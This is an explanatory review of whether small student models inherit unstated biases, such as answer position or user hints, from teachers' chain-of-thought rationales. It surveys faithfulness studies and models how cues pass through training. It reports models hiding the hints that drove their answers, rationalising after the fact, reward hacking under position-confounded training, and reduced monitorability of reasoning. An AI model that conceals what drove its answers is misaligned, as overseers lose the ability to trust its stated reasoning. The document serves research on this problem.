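# Do Student Models Inherit Their Teachers' Unstated Biases Through Chain-of-Thought Rationales?

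## Rationale distillation and the biases that rationales leave out

Large language models tend to answer hard questions better when they first write out the intermediate steps. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought, or a rationale. Small models do this badly on their own, so developers often train them on rationales written by a larger model. In this procedure, called rationale distillation, the larger model is the teacher and the smaller one is the student.

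A rationale sometimes leaves out part of how the model reached its answer. A model may pick an option because it is listed first, or because the user seemed to favour it, and then write an argument that mentions neither reason. A student trained on such rationales might learn the preference along with the argument. This is hard to tell, because a student that favours the first option may have copied the habit from its teacher or had it before training. It may also have learned only to write arguments for answers it would have given anyway.

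### How the training works

Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) set out an early version of rationale distillation in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*. They prompted a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters to think step by step and write a rationale and a final answer to each question. They kept only the records whose final answer was correct, a step known as a correctness filter, and used them to fine-tune students 25 to 2,500 times smaller than the teacher. For some tasks they sampled up to 64 rationales per question, so that the student trained on several routes to the same answer. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, a student with 6.7 billion parameters went from 5% correct to 33% with one rationale per question and to 53% with many.

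A training record, here an invented one, has two parts:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Pens cost £2 for three. How much do twelve pens cost? (A) £6 (B) £8 (C) £12 (D) £24 |
| Completion | Twelve pens make four groups of three. Each group costs £2, so the four groups cost £8. The answer is (B). |

The student reads the prompt and learns to predict the completion one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Write $x_i$ for the prompt of record $i$, $y_{i,t}$ for token $t$ of its completion, which has $T_i$ tokens, and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities that a student with weights $\theta$ assigns. Over $N$ records, training lowers the loss

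$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,t-1}\right).$$

The loss is small when the student gives high probability to the tokens the teacher wrote. Every token has the same weight, including the letter "B" at the end of the record above, which is one of a few dozen tokens. The loss does not depend on whether the rationale was the real reason for the answer.

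In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) instead trained the student on two separate tasks, predicting the answer and writing the rationale, with a prompt prefix to indicate which one to do. The total loss was the answer loss plus λ times the rationale loss. On one benchmark, their 770-million-parameter student, trained on 80% of the available data, beat a 540-billion-parameter model prompted with a few examples. The student could also answer without writing a rationale. Today's reasoning models write the rationale before the answer, as in Ho and colleagues' records.

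The correctness filter checks only the final answer, so flawed reasoning can pass through it. Ho and colleagues read their teacher's completions with correct answers on a task about dates and found reasoning errors in 27.6% of them. They noted that the problem is worst with multiple-choice questions, where a bad argument can easily reach the correct answer, and warned that the student might inherit the teacher's biases. The filter may also matter less for accuracy than expected. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), students trained on traces with wrong final answers stayed competitive with those trained on traces with right ones, across several teachers and students. If this result holds up, much of what a student learns from a trace is its manner of reasoning rather than its conclusion.

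Training models on reasoning written by larger models is clearly routine in 2026, though nobody seems to have counted how many models learn this way. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) lists several projects built on such reasoning (Sky-T1, s1K, Bespoke-Stratos, OpenThoughts) and describes SFT on these ready-made traces as practical and competitive for smaller models. The practice is appealing because the gains can be large. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a Llama model with 3 billion parameters solved under 1% of the grade-school problems in the GSM8K benchmark before training, 3% after training on questions and answers alone, and between 52% and 55% after training on traces from three commercial models. The traces helped much less on the harder MATH benchmark, where the model scored 12% to 16%, compared with 11% for answers alone.

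Some developers show the teacher the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it, as in the distillation baseline of *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026). Others use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores it token by token.

### Cues and unstated biases

A cue is a feature of the prompt that points to an answer without being evidence for it. The simplest cue is an option's position. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small model asked which type of energy a radiator gives off. When "heat" was option A, the model correctly chose A. When "heat" moved to B, C or D, the model still chose A, which now read "electrical", "solar" or "light". "Heat" still received between 32% and 44% of the probability in those three orders, so the model's wrong choices were due to position rather than plain ignorance.

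Phi-3-mini answered that question directly. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) showed that a written rationale may neither remove such an effect nor reveal it. The study tested two cues on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. The first was a set of worked examples, placed before the question, with the options reordered so that the right answer was always (A). The second was an answer suggested by the user. Both cues pulled the models towards the indicated option, and the rationales argued for that option on other grounds without mentioning the cue. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. That figure is dated because the models are old, but almost everyone in the field has since borrowed the two cues.

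A bias is unstated when a cue changes the answer but the rationale does not mention the cue. Many papers call such a bias "unverbalized."

Two rates describe a model's unstated bias. The cue-following rate is the share of questions on which the model switches to the wrong option suggested by a cue, out of those it answers correctly without the cue. The acknowledgement rate is the share of these switched answers whose rationales mention the cue.

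In an invented example, a model answers 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly. An experimenter then adds a remark favouring one wrong option to every prompt and runs the model again. The model switches to the favoured option on 20 of those 80 questions, so the cue-following rate is 20/80, or 25%. It switches to some other wrong option on another 3, which do not count. Of the 20 rationales for the favoured option, 9 mention the remark, so the acknowledgement rate is 9/20, or 45%. The other 11 answers, 14% of the 80, show an unstated bias. The 3 switches to other wrong options give a rough idea of the noise. If random switches spread evenly over the three wrong options, one or two of the 20 would have happened without any remark.

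Published figures often use other denominators. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, divides the number of changed answers by all runs with a cue. In the example, this gives 20/100 if the model does not switch to the favoured option on any of the 20 questions it got wrong. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, divides mentions of the cue by all runs with a cue, whether or not the cue changed the answer. If the model in the example also mentions the remark in 12 of the 80 runs where it did not follow it, Mehta's figure is 21/100, while the acknowledgement rate is 45%.

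### How often current models mention the cue

The best-known earlier measurement is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), which planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In the same study, models that had learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning (training that rewards high-scoring outputs) mentioned the hints in fewer than 2% of cases.

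Young repeated the design on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six cues that all pointed to wrong answers. The models changed their answers 10,276 times and acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of active parameters explained almost none of the variation. It also varied by cue. Models acknowledged a supposedly leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9%, and a claim that they had given the answer before 35.5%.

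DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% here, against 39% in the earlier work. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The method of judging can change the rate even more. For the professor's opinion, the 53.9% comes from a Claude model that judged whether the rationale depended on the hint. A second method, which accepted any matching phrase and asked a panel of models only about the unclear cases, gave 97.3%. Presumably many rationales mention the professor and then present the argument for the professor's answer as independent. Whether that counts as disclosure depends on the definition, so comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons of rates across studies.

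Young also tested position as a cue by reordering the options so that a chosen wrong answer appeared at (A). This changed only 186 answers in nearly 6,000 runs, about 3%, and Young left those cases out of the main acknowledgement figures because there is no inserted text for a rationale to refer to. The acknowledgement rate of current models is therefore close to unknown for position, the cue that is hardest to put into words.

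Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, tested 15 open-weight models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters on questions that called for a stance rather than a fact. The cue was the user's own leaning, for instance political. To count as faithful, a rationale had to state a decision to tailor the answer to that leaning, not just mention it. Pooled over the models, answers followed the user's leaning in 43% to 58% of cases. Every model stated the decision less often when it had to infer the leaning from raw material such as emails, and less often when the same text came through a tool instead of in the user's message. The share of answers that followed the leaning without such a statement in the rationale was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the text came through a tool. Tests that put an explicit hint in the user's message therefore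 probably overstate somewhat how faithful the models' rationales are.

Mehta also covered commercial models in December 2025. Across 11 models, 20.7% of runs with a hint mentioned it. Among the models with several hundred trials, the rate ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of these omissions are harmless, since a model that ignores a hint has little reason to discuss it. The result for hints about what a user believes is more troubling, because models followed those 45.5% of the time and mentioned them 43.6% of the time. When told to report any hint, models mentioned hints 100% of the time, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of prompts that contained none.

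No comparable public figures exist for the strongest models of late 2026. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish about how well an overseer can rely on their models' reasoning. None of the three reports all five of the audit's indicators, which include faithfulness. OpenAI has disclosed a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, and Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor than its earlier models. Monitorability is broader than acknowledgement of cues, so these statements do not show how often the models acknowledge cues. But they make it unsafe to assume that newer teachers are more open than the ones researchers have measured.

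### Hidden thinking and visible answers

Reasoning models write two texts. There is a long stretch of thinking, which the user may never see, and then a shorter answer with some justification. In a companion paper, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the two texts separately for words related to the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the hinted wrong option:

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
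|---|---|
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B used such words in its thinking in 93% of 819 cases but never in its visible answer. Qwen3.5-27B used them in its thinking and then left them out of its answer in only about a fifth of cases.

Young suggests that a model rewarded during training only for a correct final answer may learn to leave the hint out of the visible text, where it could look suspicious, and keep it in the thinking, where it is useful. Young did not train any models to test this hypothesis. Differences in length probably also explain part of the result. The thinking typically runs to thousands of tokens, and the search list included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which will turn up by chance in a text that long, while a visible answer of little more than a letter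 has no room for them.

Whatever its cause, the gap matters for distillation because developers must choose which text to put in the training records. Suppose a developer built records from the cases Young collected. If the records included the thinking, about 12% would have a cue-driven answer but no mention of the cue. With the same teacher and the same choices, that share would rise to about 67% if the records included only the visible answers.

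Often the developer can't choose to train on the teacher's raw reasoning. Davies and Bearman note that companies have reason to keep it private, because competitors could train on it, so an outsider may get only a summary or an answer. Students in *The Distillation Game* still learned a fair amount from summaries, so people will keep using them. *TraceForge* (2026) describes another workaround, which is to keep the strong teacher's answer and synthesise new reasoning to go with it. Only the answer is then the teacher's text, so a rationale that omits a cue is not evidence that the teacher would have omitted it.

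All of Young's cues pointed to wrong answers, so a correctness filter would remove those records and keep ones in which the cue happened to point to the right answer. There is little evidence on such cases, but Young reports an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The experiment covered only one model and one kind of puzzle, but if the pattern is general, filtering for correct answers mostly removes records that mention the cue and keeps records that don't.

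### Position bias when models reason aloud

Writing a rationale does not reliably remove position bias. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had models choose between two investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a level of risk. They swapped the order of the portfolios to measure position bias in log-odds, where zero means no bias and positive values mean a bias toward the first option. Then they asked four models with 8 to 9 billion parameters to explain their reasoning before choosing.

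| Model | Bias without reasoning | Bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.31 | −1.14 |

For Llama, this means the odds of choosing the first of two equally attractive portfolios rose from about 1.2:1 to nearly 14:1. The bias grew in three models, and in the fourth it switched to the second option and became stronger. Reasoning also made the models more decisive in general, which inflates all these numbers but does not fully explain the increase. Buchanan and Foster separately estimate how strongly each model responds to expected return. Dividing the bias by that estimate shows how many percentage points of return being listed first is worth to the model. For Llama, this rises from about 4.5 points to about 14, and its magnitude also grows for the other three models.

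The test is narrow because it covers only four small models and has no right answer for the reasoning to find. In the same paper, when choices were made without reasoning, position never decided the outcome if one portfolio was plainly better. It decided 14% of the choices that traded return against risk, and 42% of those where the two options were about equally good by the model's own standards.

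On questions that do have a right answer, most of the evidence suggests that reasoning reduces position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) placed the correct option at A for every question in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, then at B, C and D, and measured the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy across the four placements. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the gap from 15.3 points to 5.1 for the smallest Qwen3 model and from 8.1 to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. Models with an extended thinking mode showed almost no position bias. But the gap rose from 1.6 to 3.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2 when it reasoned without its thinking mode, and from 2.2 to 8.1 for GPT-5.2 when the prompt included worked examples with reasoning. The gap was also smaller in English. With reasoning, one mid-sized Qwen3 model had a gap of 3.4 points in English and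 27.5 in Japanese.

The two results are compatible if reasoning helps mainly by finding the answer. When the model finds the answer, the position of the options has little effect on its choice. When the options are close or the question is too hard for the model, the rationale may just justify whichever option the model already favored. Results on harder tests fit this explanation. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that moving the options or the correct answer on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, shifted the scores of reasoning models, mostly by more than 5 points.

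In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared an original research design with a copy that contained a planted flaw, and often chose correctly in one order and wrongly in the other. When they chose correctly, their rationales were usually sound. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the planted flaw in 92% of its correct choices, although it had one of the most visible position effects of any model tested. A reader would find nothing wrong with such a rationale, even though the order of presentation had helped to determine whether the model noticed the flaw at all. A developer who kept only the correct answers would keep these rationales too.

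Teachers can also introduce position bias into the training data without writing biased rationales, because developers sometimes have models write the questions as well as the reasoning. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models writing multiple-choice questions spread the correct answers unevenly over the letters, and that larger models did not reliably spread them more evenly. In a training set made of such questions, guessing the most common letter is right more often than guessing at random.

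## Theory: how an unstated cue can reach a student

Small models follow cues before they have learned anything from a teacher, and almost any fine-tuning changes how often they do so. To isolate the teacher's contribution, an experimenter has to train two students. Both start from the same base model and see the same prompts, and the same correctness filter selects their records. One learns from a teacher with the bias and the other from a teacher without it. If $F$ is a student's cue-following rate after training, the inherited bias is

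$$I = F_{\text{biased teacher}} - F_{\text{unbiased teacher}}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model follows a cue on 20% of questions before training, 45% after learning from a biased teacher, and 38% after learning from an unbiased one. Someone who compared the biased teacher's student only with the same model before training would report 25 points of inherited bias. But 18 of those points also appear with the unbiased teacher, which leaves 7 to attribute to the teacher's bias. The 18-point increase might occur because training on long written arguments makes a student more likely to defend whichever option it already favours. Or the student may lose some knowledge during training, so that a cue can change its answer on more questions.

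The choice of control can greatly change the measured effect. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), Llama students trained by reinforcement learning with language models as judges, and the judges often rejected correct answers to questions about countries. On new questions of this kind that Llama reliably got right, these students refused to answer 83% of the time, compared with 3% for students trained with an answer key and 42% for students trained with equally strict random rejections. About half of the 80-point gap between the judges and the answer key therefore came from strict grading in general, and the other 41 points came from the particular answers the judges rejected.

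The simplest unbiased teacher is the same model working without the cue. The experimenter collects its rationales on clean prompts, then adds the cue to each prompt before giving it to the control student, so that both students see the same prompts. The control student therefore sees many prompts with a cue that the answer doesn't follow. Its cue-following rate may fall below where it started, and $I$ includes that fall as inherited bias. The two students will also answer different sets of questions correctly without the cue, so their cue-following rates will have different denominators. It is safer to compare them on the questions that both answer correctly without it.

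### How far a hint moves an answer

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured a cue's strength more finely than counting switched answers allows. They told three reasoning models with 2 to 4 billion parameters that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a certain option was the answer. For two of the models they sampled 500 answers per question with each hint and 500 without, and for the third they sampled 200.

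A simple rule described the results well. If $p(i)$ is the probability of option $i$ without a hint, a hint towards $i$ changes it to $p_h(i)$, where

$$\log\frac{p_h(i)}{1-p_h(i)} = \log\frac{p(i)}{1-p(i)} + \delta, \qquad \delta = \alpha_s + \eta_{q,i}.$$

The other options keep their proportions to one another. This is an exponential tilt: the hint multiplies the weight of one option by $e^{\delta}$, and the probabilities then rescale to add up to one. The term $\alpha_s$ depends on the source of the hint. The term $\eta_{q,i}$ depends on the question and the option, and it averages about zero whatever the starting probability, at least between 10% and 90%. The average shift in log-odds is therefore nearly constant, while the change in probability is not. The dog's opinion alone produced an average shift of at least 2 in Qwen and Gemma, and a shift of exactly 2 has these effects:

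| Probability without the hint | Probability with the hint |
|---|---|
| 5% | 28% |
| 25% | 71% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 95% | 99% |

The rule removed 93% to 98% of the error that comes from assuming the hint does nothing. Nobody knows yet whether the rule holds for much larger models.

The shift has little to do with evidence. A source that is right 25% of the time on four-option questions is no better than chance, so its opinion should cause no shift, but Qwen and Gemma still moved towards the suggested option. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.89 to the shift, but it added 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma.

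The tilt matters for distillation partly because it shows a weakness in the cue-following rate, which also depends on the student's confidence. Take two students with the same shift of 2. Without the cue, one gives the cued wrong option a probability of 5%, and the other, less confident student gives it 15%. With the cue, these become 28% and 57%. The less confident student follows the cue twice as often, though the cue shifts both equally. If a biased teacher also produces a less confident student, some of the 7 points in the example above could come from lower confidence rather than a larger shift.

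Guo and colleagues also split the shift in a trained model into parts, and the same split works for a student. Let $A$ be the shift that the hint caused before training. Let $B$ be the amount by which training moved the hinted option's log-odds on prompts with the hint, and $C$ the amount by which it moved them on prompts without the hint. Then the shift after training is $A + B - C$. Two students with the same base model share $A$, so it cancels, and the inherited bias in log-odds is

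$$I_{\text{log-odds}} = (B - C)_{\text{biased teacher}} - (B - C)_{\text{unbiased teacher}}.$$

$C$ is easy to overlook. When Guo and colleagues rewarded a small synthetic model for following hints, its answers to prompts without hints also changed substantially, even though that stage of training included no such prompts.

### When the cue stays in the prompt

The cue can reach the student most directly when the student's training prompts still contain it. The SFT loss is lowest when the student gives each completion the same probability as the teacher did for that prompt. With enough data and capacity, the student would therefore copy the teacher's shift $\delta$. It would also mention the cue at the same rate, so if 45% of the teacher's cue-driven rationales mention it, about 45% of the student's would too.

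More data does not help, because the student only copies the teacher more exactly. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, proved a version of this for the simpler setting where teacher and student are both regression models. Their teacher oversmooths its predictions by a fixed amount, and its training data come from a different distribution than the student's. They construct a case in which the error of a student that matches this teacher stays above some constant at any sample size, even with the best choice of smoothing for the student.

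Their alternative has the teacher predict the student's errors instead of the answers. If a teacher always predicts half of the true value, and the true value is 8, a student that matches the teacher learns 4 and stays there. With the alternative method, the student starts at 0, which is 8 too low. The teacher estimates the error at 4, so the student moves up to 4. The student is now 4 too low, so the teacher estimates 2 and the student moves to 6, then to 7, and so on towards 8. The method needs true answers for some of the data, since otherwise there are no errors to learn from. It also needs a teacher that responds at least a little to each kind of error, because a teacher that always predicted zero would never correct anything.

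Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Iterative Calibration and Learning*, extended the theory to models that write one token at a time. In their example, a teacher gives yes-or-no verdicts on eight prompts and earns a higher reward than any student could. It behaves ideally on six of them. The other two have opposite correct verdicts, but the teacher leans weakly towards "yes" on both. The student can only tell the prompts apart as two groups of four, so it must use the same probability of "yes" for every prompt in a group. The best possible student would say "yes" 62% of the time in one group and 50% in the other, while a student that matches the teacher says it 58% and 57% of the time. Penalising the student for departing from the pretrained model does not close this gap, however large or small the penalty. The example shows why a strong teacher does not guarantee the best possible student,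 because a small student that cannot tell apart prompts its teacher can will learn the teacher's average tendency across them. Hu and colleagues have not tried their proposed correction on real language models.

Training partly on true labels dilutes a teacher's bias. In *PCoreSet*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers with a weight of $\lambda$ on the true label and $1-\lambda$ on the teacher's prediction. They prove that a student that fits this target closely will make predictions close to the same weighted average. If $\lambda$ is 0.3 and the teacher assigns a wrong option a probability of 40%, the student will assign it about 28%. Rationale distillation usually has no true-label term, so the true label affects the student only through the correctness filter.

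### When the developer strips the cue

A developer can delete a user's remark from the prompt and keep what the teacher wrote in response to it. The theory of this case comes mainly from on-policy self-distillation, in which one model plays both roles: as teacher it sees a reference solution, and as student it does not. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, and Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, reach the same result. The best the student can do is to reproduce the teacher's behaviour averaged over everything the hidden text might have been. If $c$ is a hidden cue and $q$ stands for the teacher's probabilities, the ideal student is

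$$p^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim P(c \mid x,\, y_{<t})}\left[\,q(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})\,\right],$$

where $x$ is the prompt without the cue and $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. Research on imitation learning calls the resulting loss an imitation gap, and *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) traces the theory of teachers with private information back to 2009.

The average's effect on the student's answers depends on the cues. If users' remarks favour each option equally often, the average favours none of them, and the teacher only looks less accurate. But people tend to make the same plausible mistakes. If most remarks on a question name the same wrong option, that option appears too often in the stripped records, and the student learns the mistake as fact. A test of cue-following would miss this, because the student gets the question wrong even with no cue in the prompt, and the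 cue-following rate excludes such questions.

Rationales differ because the average depends on the text so far, and the opening of a one-sided argument reveals which option the teacher was going to choose. A puzzle in *PAST* (2026) helps show why this matters. A student writes a string of, say, ten random bits and succeeds if they are all the same, which happens about once in 512 attempts. The teacher knows the last bit of the student's string and would write that bit at every position, so it always succeeds when it writes the string itself. But in on-policy distillation the teacher scores the student's text, and the student learns nothing. The earlier bits in that text give no clue to the last one, so the teacher's advice averages out to 50/50 at every position, which is what the student was already doing.

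With SFT, the opposite would happen. The student would train on the teacher's own strings, which are all zeros or all ones, so it would learn to write a random first bit and then repeat it, and it would succeed every time. The same mechanism applies to arguments. From one-sided rationales, a student can learn that a text which opens in favour of an option keeps favouring it to the end. Such a student has gained no preference for any option, but it will be less likely to reverse an initial leaning, even one caused by a cue that its teacher never saw.

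Real training can drift away from the ideal of the averaged teacher. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the student began to refer to a "reference solution" that it could not see, and did so increasingly often over 100 training steps. Its accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. They explain that each example pulls the student towards its own hidden solution. These pulls cancel on average, but not necessarily over the course of training, and the student gradually learns to guess the hidden text from the question. The equivalent for a stripped cue would be a student that memorises which option the deleted remark favoured on each training question.

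Hidden text also matters more on some problems than on others. Hossain and colleagues cut off a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's attempts partway and let the model continue with or without the reference solution. The reference raised the success rate from 37% to 77% on attempts that had originally failed, but only from 95% to 99% on those that had succeeded. If cues behave similarly, a stripped cue will leave its strongest traces on questions the teacher finds hard.

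### Option order and the habit of arguing towards an answer

Multiple-choice options have to appear in some order, so a developer can't remove the order from the prompt and can only shuffle the options. Shuffling before the teacher answers spreads the correct answers evenly over the letters, but a teacher that chooses A too often will still do so, and the student will train on those answers. If the developer instead shuffles the finished records and changes the letters in each rationale to match, the teacher's extra A answers spread over all four letters. The rationale still favours the option that originally came first, but the prompt no longer shows which option that was, just as when a remark is stripped.

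Training can create a position bias as well as pass one on. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning on maths questions in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. Many of these models then chose option A too often on a test where the right answer's position was random. The preference emerged during training, and its strength varied widely between models. The study used reinforcement learning rather than distillation, but a student trained on the answers of a teacher that chooses A too often is exposed to much the same pattern.

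A student can also pick up a way of arguing without picking up any particular cue. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) studied teachers that see the correct answer while they write. When the experimenters replaced that answer with a random wrong one, the teachers' reasoning arrived at the wrong answer four to five times as often as the reasoning of teachers with no answer in their prompts. The paper argues that a student inherits this pattern of reasoning backward from an answer, even though it never sees an answer in advance. The experiment tested only the teachers, so the claim about the student rests on how the training loss works. But rationales of this kind do seem to affect the students trained on them. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), they lowered accuracy even in students from a different model family.

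The inheritance formula can miss such a habit. Suppose both teachers argue towards fixed answers and differ only in whether they follow a cue. Both students acquire the habit, which may make both more open to cues, and the subtraction removes this shared effect. In the earlier example, some of the 18 points that appeared with the unbiased teacher could come from this habit. To measure the habit, an experimenter needs a control teacher that works out its answers. Subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from text with no visible connection to it, may be another route.

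### What a correctness filter leaves behind

A cue can still predict the answers in the records that pass a correctness filter. In a hypothetical set of 800 four-option questions, a cue points to an option at random and is right on 200 of them. When the cue is right, the teacher answers correctly 90% of the time. When the cue is wrong, the teacher answers correctly 45% of the time, follows the cue 40% of the time and makes another mistake 15% of the time.

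| Teacher's answer | Cue right (200 questions) | Cue wrong (600 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 180 | 270 |
| The cued wrong option | 0 | 240 |
| Another wrong option | 20 | 90 |

Before filtering, the teacher's answer matches the cue in 420 of the 800 records, or 52.5%. The filter keeps the 450 records with correct answers, and the teacher's answer matches the cue in 180 of them, or 40%. If the teacher were unbiased and its mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong options, the rate would be 25% both before and after filtering. The filter therefore removes a little under half of the excess over 25%.

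The size of the trace that remains after filtering depends on the ratio of the teacher's accuracy when the cue is right to its accuracy when the cue is wrong, here 0.90/0.45, or 2. Filtering multiplies the chance odds of agreement, 1 to 3, by this ratio, which gives odds of 2 to 3, or 40%. Any teacher that is more accurate with a helpful cue than with a misleading one will leave such a trace.

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) analyses the same effect in tests that look only at questions a model answered correctly. A correct answer can come from the reasoning or from a shortcut. Even if the two are unrelated across all answers, they become related among correct ones, because a model whose reasoning failed must have reached the correct answer some other way. Statisticians call this collider bias. Hard questions are also underrepresented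 in the sample, since models are less likely to answer them correctly. The same logic applies when training data is filtered for correct answers.

Every filtered record ends in the correct answer, so a student that can solve the question can predict the recorded answer without the cue. The cue helps only on questions the student cannot solve, but a small model has many of those. Without the filter, even a student that imitated the teacher perfectly would learn to follow the cue, because the teacher followed it.

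A developer who knew about the cue could reweight the records. Counting each of the 180 records with a correct cue as half a record brings agreement back to 25%. But suppose half of the 800 questions are easy and half are hard. On easy questions, the teacher is right 95% of the time with a correct cue and 75% with a wrong one. On hard questions, the figures are 85% and 15%. These average to the 90% and 45% used above.

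| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct records with a right cue | 95 | 85 |
| Correct records with a wrong cue | 225 | 45 |
| Agreement after filtering | 30% | 65% |
| Agreement after reweighting | 17% | 49% |

On hard questions, the cue still matches the answer in about half of the reweighted records, twice the chance rate. A student that can roughly tell hard questions from easy ones could learn to follow the cue on the hard ones, where it most needs help. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) uses sentiment classification to make the general point that balancing every single word in a dataset can still leave pairs of words that predict the label. Balancing more and more combinations eventually removes what the model was supposed to learn.

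Reweighting easy and hard questions separately would fix this example, but only if the developer can measure difficulty and no other feature matters. Alternatively, the developer can show the teacher each question four times, with the cue on a different option each time, and keep the question only if the teacher is right every time. The cue then matches the answer in exactly a quarter of the records at every level of difficulty, but this filter removes most of the hard questions.

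### Justification after the fact, or a nudge at many steps

Whether a rationale itself carries a bias depends on how the teacher came to write it. On one account, the model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a simple probe could predict a model's final answer from its internal activations before the model had written any reasoning. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction changed the model's answer. Some of the resulting rationales relied on false premises, and others drew conclusions that did not follow from their premises. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) found that probes could predict whether a model would rationalise a hint before it had written any reasoning. The probes did about as well as another language model that read the whole rationale.

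In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) propose instead that a cue nudges the reasoning at many steps. They gave questions with a hint towards a wrong answer to DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, itself a student trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they picked a rationale that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the opening of that rationale into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times, then repeated this with the opening extended by one sentence each time. The more of the rationale they copied, the more often the model ended at the hinted answer, and the rate usually climbed gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. These models often begin to reconsider with the word "Wait", which appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

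Small nudges can add up to a large effect. Suppose a model's reasoning has ten points that can each favour or oppose an option, and the model chooses the option if at least six favour it. If each point has a 50% chance of favouring the option, the model chooses it 38% of the time. If a cue raises that chance to 60%, the model chooses it 63% of the time.

The evidence does not clearly favour either account. A probe may be detecting only that a hint is present and that the question is hard, which together predict much of the outcome even if the model has not decided anything. A rationale written to defend an answer fixed in advance would also reveal that answer gradually, so it could produce the climb that Macar and colleagues saw. The exponential tilt describes only final answers, so it cannot distinguish the two accounts. Models may well decide early when a question looks easy and drift towards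 an answer when it doesn't.

For a student, though, the two accounts lead to different predictions:

| Training records | If the teacher justifies a fixed answer | If the cue nudges many steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cue in the prompt, no filter | The student learns to choose the cued option and then defend it | The student learns to lean towards the cued option at each step |
| Cue stripped, correct answers only | No trace of the cue, though perhaps a habit of defending answers | Rationales with fewer second thoughts, which the student copies |
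| Correct answers only, rationales written with the cue or without it | The two sets produce similar students | The set written with the cue produces a student that reconsiders less |

The last row describes the cleanest test, because it holds the question and the answer fixed. An experimenter would collect two correct rationales for each question from the same teacher, one written with the cue and one without, and train a student on each set. The two sets are interchangeable if a rationale depends only on the question and the answer it defends, but not if the cue shaped the steps. Balancing the cues so that they favour every option equally often would not fix this. It would remove any overall lean towards one option, but if each cue makes the teacher reconsider less, that effect is the same whichever option the cue favours, so it does not cancel.

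## Experiments in which the teacher is given a known bias

The most direct way to find out whether a student copies its teacher's bias is to give the teacher a known bias. The experimenter trains a model to prefer a certain kind of answer, and so knows which preference to look for in the students. The original model serves as the unbiased teacher in the inheritance formula.

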